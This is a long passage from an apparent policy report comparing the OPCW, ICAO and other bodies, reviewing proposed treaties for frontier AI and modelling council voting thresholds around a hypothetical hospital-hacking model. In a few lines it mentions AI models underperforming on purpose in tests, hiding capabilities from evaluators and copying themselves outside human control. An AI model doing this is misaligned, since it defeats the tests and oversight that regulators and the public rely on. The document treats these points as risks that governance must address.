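The OPCW's members meet in a Conference and elect a 41-member Executive Council. The OPCW routinely inspects declared sites, but a member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site in another country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, a rule that would be useful for AI laboratories. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, possibly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

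The OPCW's lists of chemicals are the closest precedent here for official categories of AI risk. On 4 March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, but the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list it among the chemicals under the strictest controls. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to that list.

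Under the Convention, a technical change to the lists is approved automatically if the Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. The Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, objected and made its own proposal, so the Conference had to decide. On 27 November 2019 it adopted both the Western proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first additions to the lists since states negotiated the Convention.

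The automatic procedure is a sensible way to update a technical list, but it saved no time here because a single objection stopped it. An AI body could require objections from, say, a third of its members to stop the procedure. That would prevent one host state from delaying a new category, though it might make host states less willing to join.

Some governments avoided discussing Novichok agents openly for years, partly to keep knowledge of them from spreading. A public definition of a dangerous AI capability carries a similar but smaller risk, because attackers could adopt it as a goal if it describes exactly which flaws a model must find and exploit.

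The Syrian case concerned a violation rather than the classification of a chemical. In late 2017 Russian vetoes ended a joint UN and OPCW investigation that could name those responsible for chemical attacks there. On 27 June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible. The new team could not enter Syria, so it used interviews, samples, satellite images and other evidence. On 8 April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah on three days in March 2017. Syria denied the allegation.

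On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the sites involved. Syria did not do so, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. This was 85% of the votes cast, above the two-thirds needed. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold any office in the organisation.

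This was a light penalty for using nerve gas, and it came four years after the attacks. It was almost the strongest measure the members could take alone. They could recommend that states act together against Syria, but binding sanctions would have needed the Security Council, where Russia could veto them. A membership penalty would affect an AI company even less, because a company has no vote to lose. The June 2018 decision is more worth copying, because it let a majority create a new way to find facts after a veto had ended the previous one.

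### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) grew out of a conference in Chicago in late 1944, where more than 50 states met to agree on rules for flying after the war. The United States wanted its airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The states left most commercial questions to later deals between pairs of countries. They agreed more easily on technical subjects such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, and ICAO still works mainly on such subjects.

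ICAO's Council, made up of 36 states that the members elected in 2025, adopts international standards by a two-thirds majority. A new standard takes effect unless most of ICAO's 193 members disapprove of it within a set period of at least three months. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs, and ICAO tells the other members. But over the high seas, aircraft must follow ICAO's rules of the air, and states cannot file differences from them.

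Under the Chicago Convention, states are required to recognise one another's aircraft and crew certificates only if the certificates meet the minimum standards. If a country files a difference because its rules are weaker, its airlines may be unable to land abroad.

On 22 February 2016 the Council banned shipments of lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft from 1 April, because tests had shown that they could cause fires too fierce for an aircraft's extinguishers. The ban did not cover batteries in passengers' phones and laptops. The United States did not write it into its own regulations until March 2019, although many airlines had stopped carrying the shipments much earlier. The Council meant the ban to last until it had a standard for safer packaging, which it expected by 2018, but the ban was still in force years after that.

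This restriction was quick and targeted a particular way of transporting a product with many lawful uses. A comparable AI standard might bar developers from giving a model with advanced hacking skills unsupervised internet access, while still letting vetted security firms use it under supervision.

ICAO cannot ground a type of aircraft. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States, whose regulator had certified it, on 13 March. In this emergency, the manufacturer's home regulator was slower than foreign regulators, who could act on suspicion and had no earlier approval to defend. Their bans worked because countries can refuse to let an aircraft land in their territory.

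ICAO's auditors check whether states supervise their airlines properly. In January 2015 they found serious problems in how Thailand certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai carriers from adding certain flights. Thailand did not fix the problems in time, and on 18 June ICAO published a formal safety warning. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning on 6 October 2017. The United States did not restore the rating until April 2025.

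ICAO made the finding, and other governments put pressure on Thailand by limiting access to their airports. Each government controlled its own measures, so the United States could keep its lower rating of Thailand for more than seven years after ICAO was satisfied. A country with a small AI industry might respond to such an audit as Thailand did. An audit, like a blacklist, would put much less pressure on the United States or China.

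Aviation also has a system for learning from accidents. The state where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the states where the aircraft was designed, built or registered, or where its operator is based, may take part. Investigators try to prevent another accident, and blame is decided separately. Many countries also protect pilots who report honest mistakes, unless they were grossly negligent. AI companies might report more near misses if they had similar protection. A hospital whose systems an AI agent had damaged would still want the right to sue, so a law would have to separate the safety report from the evidence in a lawsuit.

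### The four bodies compared

| | WHO | IAEA | OPCW | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the facts | Governments report; WHO asks for verification | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors and investigators | National accident investigators; ICAO auditors |
| Makes the official finding | Director-General, after expert advice | 35-member Board | Council and Conference | ICAO staff, for audits; national regulators, for aircraft |
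| Authorises measures | Director-General, but only non-binding ones | Security Council, for sanctions | Conference, for membership rights; Security Council, for sanctions | Council, for standards; national regulators, for groundings |
| Enforces | Each government, if it chooses | All UN members, through national law | The OPCW, for membership rights; all UN members, for sanctions | National regulators, by refusing flights or certificates |
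| Time taken in one case | 7 days from the committee's first advice to the COVID-19 declaration | 15 months from the finding on Iran to sanctions | 27 months from the Salisbury attack to the new listing | 39 days from the battery decision to the ban |

The periods in the last row start from different events, so they are only roughly comparable. The two shortest are for the WHO and ICAO, which did not need the Security Council or the agreement of an accused state. The WHO could also move quickly because its declaration imposed no restriction, and ICAO because it was regulating cargo, not accusing a government.

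### Limits of the analogies

Scholars have studied the nuclear comparison most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of those also stress its weaknesses. Common objections are that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that private developers play a larger role in AI, and that governments do not agree on the risks as they did after Hiroshima.

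The most serious of these problems is that models are easy to copy. Producing enriched uranium takes an industrial plant, and inspectors can weigh the result. The hospital-hacking model has 100 billion parameters, which would take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thief could carry it on a small portable drive. Once copies have spread, inspectors at the original laboratory can confirm only that it still has one.

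Some researchers therefore want to monitor the chips used to train models. Hatz cites Baker's argument that verifying an AI treaty might become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favoured controls on computing hardware, but noted that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear parallel. Chip inspections can help show whether a company is training a large model, but they cannot recover a model that has leaked.

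Inspectors would also have trouble telling permitted systems from forbidden ones. Hatz reports Hickey's argument, drawn from a Cold War missile treaty, that clearer technical differences between the two would make verification easier. Such differences are hard to draw when the same model can find a flaw for a hospital's security team or for a criminal. The user and the safeguards differ, but both can change without any visible change in the data centre.

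Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than critics of the nuclear analogy suggest. The OPCW inspects private chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets, and aviation regulators examine aircraft that private companies design and build. But a government that promises to stop a company's model needs a law to enforce that promise, which it would not need for a nuclear programme it ran itself.

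Speed is harder to deal with. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so allowing three months for objections to a new standard does little harm. Even ICAO's battery ban took longer to come into force, once the Council had decided on it, than Astra took to go from first warning to release. A developer can also change a model's safeguards overnight.

Aviation regulators have two further advantages. A crash is hard to miss, but AI companies have sometimes been unaware of what their own agents were doing. An airline also needs permission to land, whereas a model's answers arrive over the internet and a leaked copy can run on a criminal's computers. Governments could block a company's official service, but this would put less pressure on a developer with a large home market than a landing ban puts on an international airline.

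The 1944 Chicago compromise would also be difficult to repeat. Governments there set aside their dispute over routes and fares and agreed on safety. With AI, access to chips is both a subject of commercial dispute and one of the main ways to enforce a safety rule. States could agree on tests and incident reports without settling that dispute, but their agreement would lack much of the means of enforcement.

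States can agree that a technology is dangerous and still disagree on how to control it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it because it believed the plan would make the American lead permanent, according to work by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviewed. Boudreaux and colleagues thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. China could similarly see an AI agreement that froze present capabilities as a way to make an American lead permanent.

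Hatz still sees some value in the comparison, because people can learn from a nuclear policy even if it would fail for AI, and because past proposals for international control make ambitious ideas easier to discuss today. Many of the works she reviewed recommend combining features of several organisations instead of copying one.

A model that has already leaked may be more like an epidemic than like uranium. The WHO deals with pathogens, which copy themselves and cannot be recalled, so its regulations concentrate on early reports, shared data and help for affected places. Hospitals would need much the same after a leak, including details of how the attacks work and fixes for the flaws they exploit. The comparison is weaker before a release, when only one company has the model and an order to keep it there could prevent its spread altogether.

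## Proposed treaties and agencies for frontier AI

Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed new treaties and agencies that could keep a dangerous model off the market, but they disagree about who should judge models and who should restrict them. Some would leave both decisions to national regulators and have an international body check that the regulators do their job. Others would give the decisions to international experts and councils, or write limits into a treaty so that nobody has to judge each model separately.

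### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes closing markets to badly regulated AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or models. States would agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI, and the organisation would then check whether each country had put them into law and was enforcing them.

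In the hospital example, an American regulator would test the model, decide how dangerous it was and permit or refuse its release. The international organisation would not rule on the model. If the regulator failed to meet the standards, the United States could lose its certificate, and certified countries would restrict trade with it. Trager and colleagues wanted only national regulators to deal with the companies, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to allow faster responses to violations.

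Under the trade restrictions, certified countries would ban imports of any goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They might have to turn away a car, for example, if engineers had designed it with a model from such a country. They could also stop exporting chips to uncertified countries. Customs officers cannot tell which model engineers used to design a car, so the import ban would depend heavily on manufacturers' declarations.

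Sanctions normally require governments to act together to punish an offender, and they often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost. The plan would make enforcement a condition of certification, so Germany, for example, could lose its own certificate if it kept buying from an uncertified country. Governments would then have to act together to spare an offender.

The organisation's board would include technical experts and civil society groups as well as states with and without frontier developers. A small group of states could start the scheme and admit others later. The organisation could monitor companies directly for countries without enough skilled staff. The plan leaves out models that governments build for their armies or intelligence services, on the grounds that agreement about those would take longer.

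Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relied more on chip controls. He described four institutions that governments could build in stages. National regulators would require companies to report large training runs and might later require permission for them, as regulators already do for rocket launches. An International AI Agency would monitor the national regulators. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified regulators could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with companies, inside well-guarded facilities.

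To enforce the chip agreement, officials would give each advanced chip a number, record who owned it and check a random sample. Belfield also described a way to look for secret training without reading a company's data. An auditor would send a coded request to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run.

Belfield thought chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many of the steps in making them can be done by only one to three companies in the world. The nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But his plan assumes that better models will keep needing far more computation. He expected a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, in a data centre that drew as much power as a city of a million people. He acknowledged that the chip agreement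 would be much less effective if developers learned to do the same work with much less computation, or to spread it over many small sites.

He built partly on a 2023 American executive order that made companies report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and the EU have since put their own rules into effect, but neither controls the export of American chips.

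### International bodies that judge models

In 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, published *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues), which proposes a much larger role for international bodies. The proposed treaty would set shared aims and leave the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. States could then act quickly on the most urgent dangers while still arguing about how to share the benefits of AI.

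The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks, such as AI-designed weapons and loss of human control. It would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Assessed risk to the world | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets international standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system |
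| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safeguards reduce the risk |

Under the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a council would take the political decisions, including where each tier begins and how to respond to violations. A scientific commission would assess the risks of different types of model. An agency would write the licensing standards, approve the national bodies that issue licences and monitor whether states comply. A separate body would settle disputes and recommend penalties to the council. The proposal does not include a voting rule for the council, although the council's decisions could determine whether a company keeps its most valuable product.

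This design separates the science from the politics more clearly than most. Cass-Beggs and colleagues pointed out that nuclear regulators typically require the annual chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000. The council could choose a similar figure for AI, and the commission would estimate whether a model met it. If the experts disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. A developer that wanted a milder rule would then have a reason to pay for better research into risk.

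Such figures are much harder to calculate for AI than for reactors. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has similar records for a model that has never been released. Reasonable estimates for the hospital-hacking model might differ by a factor of a hundred. If the commission always used the most pessimistic estimate, it could place useful models in the strictest tiers, and governments would press it to dismiss such estimates as unreasonable.

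The pressure would be greatest at the border between "manageable" and "tolerable", where the rule changes from requiring the company to have a licence to letting only the joint laboratory run the model. The laboratory is meant to prevent companies and countries from neglecting safety as they compete. Few systems would need to go there if safety research went well. But if capabilities advanced faster than ways to control them, most frontier work might have to move to the laboratory, and even its staff would have to refrain from building the most powerful systems.

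*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would build more on existing institutions. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft and its risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

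The institutes would therefore both judge the danger and order the pause. This would save time, but the scientific assessment would no longer be separate from the decision, and most institutes would need new legal powers.

It is also unclear what evidence would justify a pause. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a test's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that Britain's institute has said its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe the argument of a researcher named Righetti that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably cannot help someone make a biological weapon, but one that can may still be of little practical help to a beginner. He wanted tests that would convince politicians, such as a controlled trial comparing beginners who use the model with beginners who don't. His first point is weaker for models that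 can underperform on purpose.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed several AI treaties, would put the burden of proof on the developer. The company would have to show that the hospital-hacking model does not give attackers real help, whereas under Righetti's approach an institute would have to show that it does. Miotti and Wasil's rule is reasonable for a pause of a few weeks, because a mistaken pause would do the company little harm and a missed danger could kill people. It would be much harsher for a pause of several years, since a company can rarely prove that nobody will ever find a harmful use for its model.

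### Limits written into a treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that could make the limits useless. A technical body under an executive council would check compliance.

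Under this design, any training run larger than the limit is illegal, so nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous. Companies would have fewer opportunities to lobby, and inspectors could stop a run before the model existed. But the limit is low. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit. People could go on using existing models that were considered safe, but companies could not train new ones on that scale, even for medicine.

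Most treaty proposals set lower limits than existing laws do. The table lists the limits that Scholefield and colleagues collected, along with MIRI's, the legal thresholds and, for comparison, three models. Tolga Bilge wrote one of the proposed treaties, and PauseAI is a campaign group.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposal, law or model |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's treaty starts to regulate |
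| 2 × 10²¹ | GPT-2, from 2019 |
| 10²² | MIRI's draft starts to monitor |
| 10²³ | Bilge's treaty allows training only in a joint laboratory |
| 10²⁴ | The 2023 certification plan starts to regulate; another Miotti and Wasil proposal allows training only in an international consortium; MIRI's draft bans training |
| 4.8 × 10²⁴ | The hospital-hacking model |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI's proposal starts to regulate; EU law presumes high-impact capabilities |
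| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, from 2023 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's treaty bans training |
| 10²⁶ | California's law on frontier models applies |

The hospital-hacking model would be illegal under MIRI's draft, but PauseAI's threshold and both legal thresholds would not cover it. Low limits cover more of the distilled models like this one, but also far more harmless models. The lowest limit in the table would cover GPT-2, which wrote short, often confused passages.

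Any fixed limit also weakens over time as developers learn to get more from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce what once took 8 × 10²⁴. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have governments review the limit in Geneva at least once a year, while other researchers wanted a review every couple of months. Governments could delegate the reviews to a technical body, but each reduction in the limit would make some companies' plans illegal.

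Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for a complete ban because testing before release and export controls are designed for dangerous tools that people use, while a superintelligent system would pursue its own goals. It adds that research on controlling such systems is far behind work on making them more capable. If that is right, a licence or an audit would provide little assurance, because the examiners could not recognise a safe system.

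Others accept that the danger is possible but think tests would reveal it early enough to stop. The choice between a ban and a system of audits depends largely on this disagreement. Audits would preserve more of the benefits if warning signs appeared in time, but a ban would be safer if capabilities could jump between tests or if a model could hide its capabilities. OpenAI's monitoring tests on Astra give some support to the second concern.

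The red lines campaign seeks to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI rather than limit computation. In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Their suggested bans included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Call, was one of the organisers. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for agreed red lines in September 2026 and told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). As of early December, governments do not appear to have adopted any such general agreement.

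Red lines are easy to explain, and governments could agree on them before they knew whose product would cross one. However, their effect depends on whether they cover what a system does or what it is able to do. A ban on using AI to hack hospitals would add little, because hacking hospitals is already a crime almost everywhere. If the ban covered any model capable of such hacking, it would stop the model before release, but defenders would not be able to use it either.

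Enforcing a ban on conduct also requires evidence of what happened. The Hong Kong commentator 中傲, in *世界開始為AI立規矩*, called for green, yellow and red categories for AI uses, with regular updates. He warned that the parties would blame one another if nobody could establish which version of a model had acted, what permissions it had and which tools it had used. A treaty with red lines would therefore have to require companies to record these details.

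### Proposals from 2026

The campaign for a new treaty gained several well-known supporters in September 2026. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments had managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that has wanted an international AI safety body since May 2023 (Robinson, *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*). Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Beatrice Walton responded to the AI companies' own warnings in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), which also called for urgent work on international law.

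Singapore has proposed a UN convention, with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. The two models imply very different duties, because states can ignore most ITU standards but must admit IAEA inspectors once they have agreed to inspections. Neither body can stop a company from releasing a product. Türkiye has also suggested a convention.

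Chinese experts have supported a system centred on the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) stresses that all countries should be represented and have equal chances to develop AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project behind it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped to write the 2023 certification plan, so researchers who want strict oversight do not all share the same politics.

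The designs with enough detail to compare divide the work as follows.

| Design | Who classifies a model | Who authorises a restriction | Main measure | Treatment of non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries (2023) | National regulators | National regulators | National rules; trade limits on uncertified countries | Limits on their AI-based goods and perhaps on chips |
| Linked institutions (2024) | National regulators, using independent tests | National regulators | Refusal of permission to train or release | No advanced chips |
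| Framework convention (2024) | Scientific commission, using the council's tiers | National licensing bodies and the council | Licence, joint laboratory or ban | Members keep computing power from them |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | Network of safety institutes | The same network | Pause in development | Outside the audits |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | Nobody; the treaty sets a compute limit | The treaty, through national law | Ban on large training runs | Pressure, with force as a last resort |
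| Red lines (2025) | Nobody in general; the treaty lists what is banned | The treaty, through national law | Ban on listed uses or behaviours | Political pressure |

### Why the United States and China would join

Although the United States and China would each have to give something up, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both.

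In an invented example, mutual restraint is worth 0 to each country, racing ahead alone is worth 10, and a race carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −200 to the country. The expected value of racing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so restraint is better. If officials believe the chance of disaster is only 1%, they get 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, and racing looks better. Two governments that reason equally well can therefore disagree about a treaty because they estimate the danger differently.

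Restraint is also a poor choice if the other side is secretly racing, because a country that holds back would face the disaster without any of the gains. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, therefore argued that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, this would remove that obstacle, but it would not persuade a government that thinks the danger is small. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

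Under the certification plan, the United States would have access to foreign markets and keep its own regulator. That access would strongly appeal to companies that earn much of their revenue abroad, provided that Europe and Asia would really close their markets otherwise. China would gain access to chips, which is the most sensitive part of the bargain for Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposed any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. It noted that at the two countries' 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

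The linked institutions would be even harder for China to accept, because its supply of advanced chips would depend on certification while the United States and its allies ran the leading project. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expected China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that kept it permanently in second place, and he wanted the United States to be ready to use trade pressure to obtain a deal that restrained both sides. Such pressure may get China to negotiate, but it could also confirm the view in the World Internet Conference's text that some countries use technology controls to gain an advantage.

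The framework convention's joint laboratory would reverse these incentives. China would gain a share in work that American companies now lead, and the United States would give up part of its advantage. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* put China only eight months behind and argued that its government cared more about catching up than about dangerous models in the hands of criminals or terrorists. On that view, Washington would be giving a rival the means to overtake it. The conditional treaty would let each country keep its companies and its own safety institute. But the treaty's value depends on whether the network could pause an American model when the American institute disagreed, and the present US government would almost certainly reject that power.

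MIRI's draft agreement would hold the United States and China to the same limit, but the United States would keep its stronger existing models and larger stock of chips. China could object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan, unless it feared superintelligence more than staying behind the United States.

Narrow red lines are the easiest for the United States and China to accept. In 2024 the two governments agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's account of their September 2026 summit affirmed that AI must remain under human control. War on the Rocks compares the dialogue and warning channel that followed to Cold War confidence-building measures, because they lack verification and enforcement. A red line without verification would be similarly weak, but negotiators could add inspections later.

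A disaster could change what both governments are willing to accept. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. Governments have acted quickly before. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* recalls how they created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s without waiting for an institution that fit perfectly. They could act as quickly on AI, although a treaty written in a panic might ban the wrong things. Cass-Beggs and colleagues gave this as a reason to prepare the rules in advance.

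### If a major developer stays outside

Each design also needs a way to influence companies in countries that have not joined. For example, the United States might stay outside and the Californian company might release the hospital-hacking model.

Under the certification plan, members would ban American goods whose production involved uncertified AI. This would hurt the United States, but by now it would also leave members' own shops short of many goods, and their hospitals, banks and government offices would lose software they use every day. The US government would know this and might doubt that members would impose the ban. Like the threat of an FATF blacklisting, the threat of a ban is more credible against a small country.

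Conditions on companies would avoid part of this problem. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr wanted countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to admit AI companies to their combined markets only after mandatory testing and independent audits. An American company could then comply even if its government had not joined. But if the government again blocked foreign testers' early access, the company would lose those markets even if it wanted to comply.

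The linked institutions could not use a chip embargo against the United States, which helps to control the supply of chips and would lead the joint project. China is a more plausible target, and an embargo would slow it down, but it already has many advanced chips and is learning to make better ones. The framework convention also depends on keeping computing power from outsiders. Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed starting with a core group of members but thought the protocol should eventually apply everywhere, since one country's system could endanger all the others. Until then, the members could protect their own networks and markets, but they could not close a data centre in California.

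The conditional treaty would face a different problem if the safety institutes paused a French model while an American competitor carried on. The pause would not protect anyone from the competitor's model, and the French company would lose its customers. Governments might accept this for a short time, but after several such cases they would probably press the institutes to stop ordering pauses, and the treaty would gradually become a reporting system.

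MIRI's draft would allow the strongest measures against a country that builds forbidden systems: sanctions, sabotage of computers and, as a last resort, their destruction. Using these measures against a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that a treaty is supposed to prevent, so the draft needs both the United States and China as leaders. Red lines are less risky but also weaker. They could shame a company and help citizens of its country demand a law, but a determined government could ignore them.

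None of these plans deals well with models that have already spread. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and that a regime covering only Western developers would not reach these models. If China joined later, it could stop its companies from publishing the next version, but existing users, including hospitals and criminals, would still have the old one.

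## Voting rules, vetoes and protection against misuse

Cass-Beggs and colleagues left open how their council would vote. A voting rule largely determines how strong the evidence of danger must be before a body can act. It also affects how easily a government can misuse a restriction, for instance to hold back a foreign competitor, and whether anyone can end a restriction that is no longer needed.

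### How sure a government has to be

Suppose a government is deciding whether to support a 90-day halt to the hospital-hacking model. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the harm a needless halt would do, L the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and e the share of that loss the halt would prevent.

If the danger is real, the halt saves eL. If it is not, the halt wastes C. On average, the government gains from supporting it when

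p × eL > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + eL).

The right-hand side is the government's threshold. For example, a needless halt might cost a country with no AI developers $20 million by depriving its hospitals and firms of a useful tool. If attacks would cost the country $300 million and the halt would prevent 60% of that, or $180 million, its threshold is 20 / (20 + 180), or 10%.

The host state has more at stake. A needless halt would cost it $1.2 billion in lost sales and taxes. If the system is dangerous, a halt would prevent 60% of a $3 billion loss, or $1.8 billion. The host state should therefore vote for a halt only if the probability of danger is above 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.8), or 40%. If testers put that probability at 25%, the other country should vote for the halt and the host state against it, even if both accept the testers' estimate.

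These numbers are invented, and governments cannot easily put a price on hospital deaths. The formula also omits the cost of the halt when the danger is real. If a government counts C whether or not the danger is real, its threshold becomes C / eL, about 11% for the first country and 67% for the host state.

The threshold depends on the measure as well as on the country. If the model's weights had leaked and a halt would prevent only 10% of the loss, the host state's threshold would rise from 40% to 80%. A 30-day halt that cost $400 million and prevented 40% of the loss would lower it to 25%. Negotiators who cannot get better evidence can therefore sometimes win over a reluctant government by proposing a milder measure.

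### From one government to a vote

If all members of a council accept the same estimate of p, a proposal that needs nine votes passes once p exceeds the ninth-lowest of their thresholds. In the Security Council, p must also exceed the highest threshold among the five permanent members, because any of them can veto the proposal. This assumes that no member abstains.

In this hypothetical example, the ten elected members have thresholds of 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 25 and 30%. The permanent members have thresholds of 14, 22, 28, 33 and 40%, with the host state at 40%. The table compares the Security Council's rule with others that a treaty council of the same 15 states could adopt.

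| Voting rule | Votes needed out of 15 | The council acts when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 18% |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 22% |
| Four-fifths | 12 | 28% |
| Security Council | 9, with all five permanent members in favour | 40% |

The veto matters much more here than the size of the majority, but this depends on how members' thresholds are distributed. If six members shared the host state's threshold of 40%, a two-thirds council would also have to wait for 40%, while a simple majority could still act earlier. If the host state abstained in the Security Council, the next-highest threshold among the permanent members, 33%, would apply.

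A lower threshold is not always better. If a council acted whenever the probability of danger was 20%, four out of five of its restrictions would be needless. A council of one host state and 14 countries like the one without developers would lose a total of $1.48 billion from a needless halt, while a halt would prevent $4.32 billion in losses if the danger was real. For the group as a whole, a halt is therefore worthwhile when the probability of danger is above about 26%.

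A simple majority would act at 10%, because the other 14 countries would bear little of the host state's cost. With a veto, the host state could block action until 40%, because it would not count the other countries' losses. Requiring a high majority without a veto would prevent members from acting too late, but not too early. If all members shared the cost of compensating developers for mistaken halts, the majority would have a reason to wait for better evidence.

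Governments will not always agree on p, either. The host state may have intelligence or test results that others have not seen, or it may understate the danger to protect a company. Other members can tell the difference only if independent testers have had access to the model.

### How much power a seat carries

The Shapley-Shubik index, introduced in 1954, measures how often a member's vote would be decisive. If the 15 members of the Security Council joined the supporters of a proposal one by one, in random order, one member's arrival would give the proposal the votes it needs to pass. Each member's index is its chance of being that member.

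An elected member is decisive only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. Its chance of being ninth is 1 in 15. The eight members before it could be any of 3,003 groups drawn from the other 14, and 84 of those groups contain all five permanent members and three elected ones. The elected member's share is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003 = 4/2,145, or about 0.19%.

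*Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) explains that a permanent member is decisive when the other four permanent members and at least four elected ones have already joined. All the shares add up to one, so the permanent members' share can be found by subtraction, without counting the orders in which this happens. The ten elected members have 40/2145 between them, which leaves 2105/2145 for the five permanent members, or 421/2145 each. That is about 19.6%, more than 100 times the share of an elected member.

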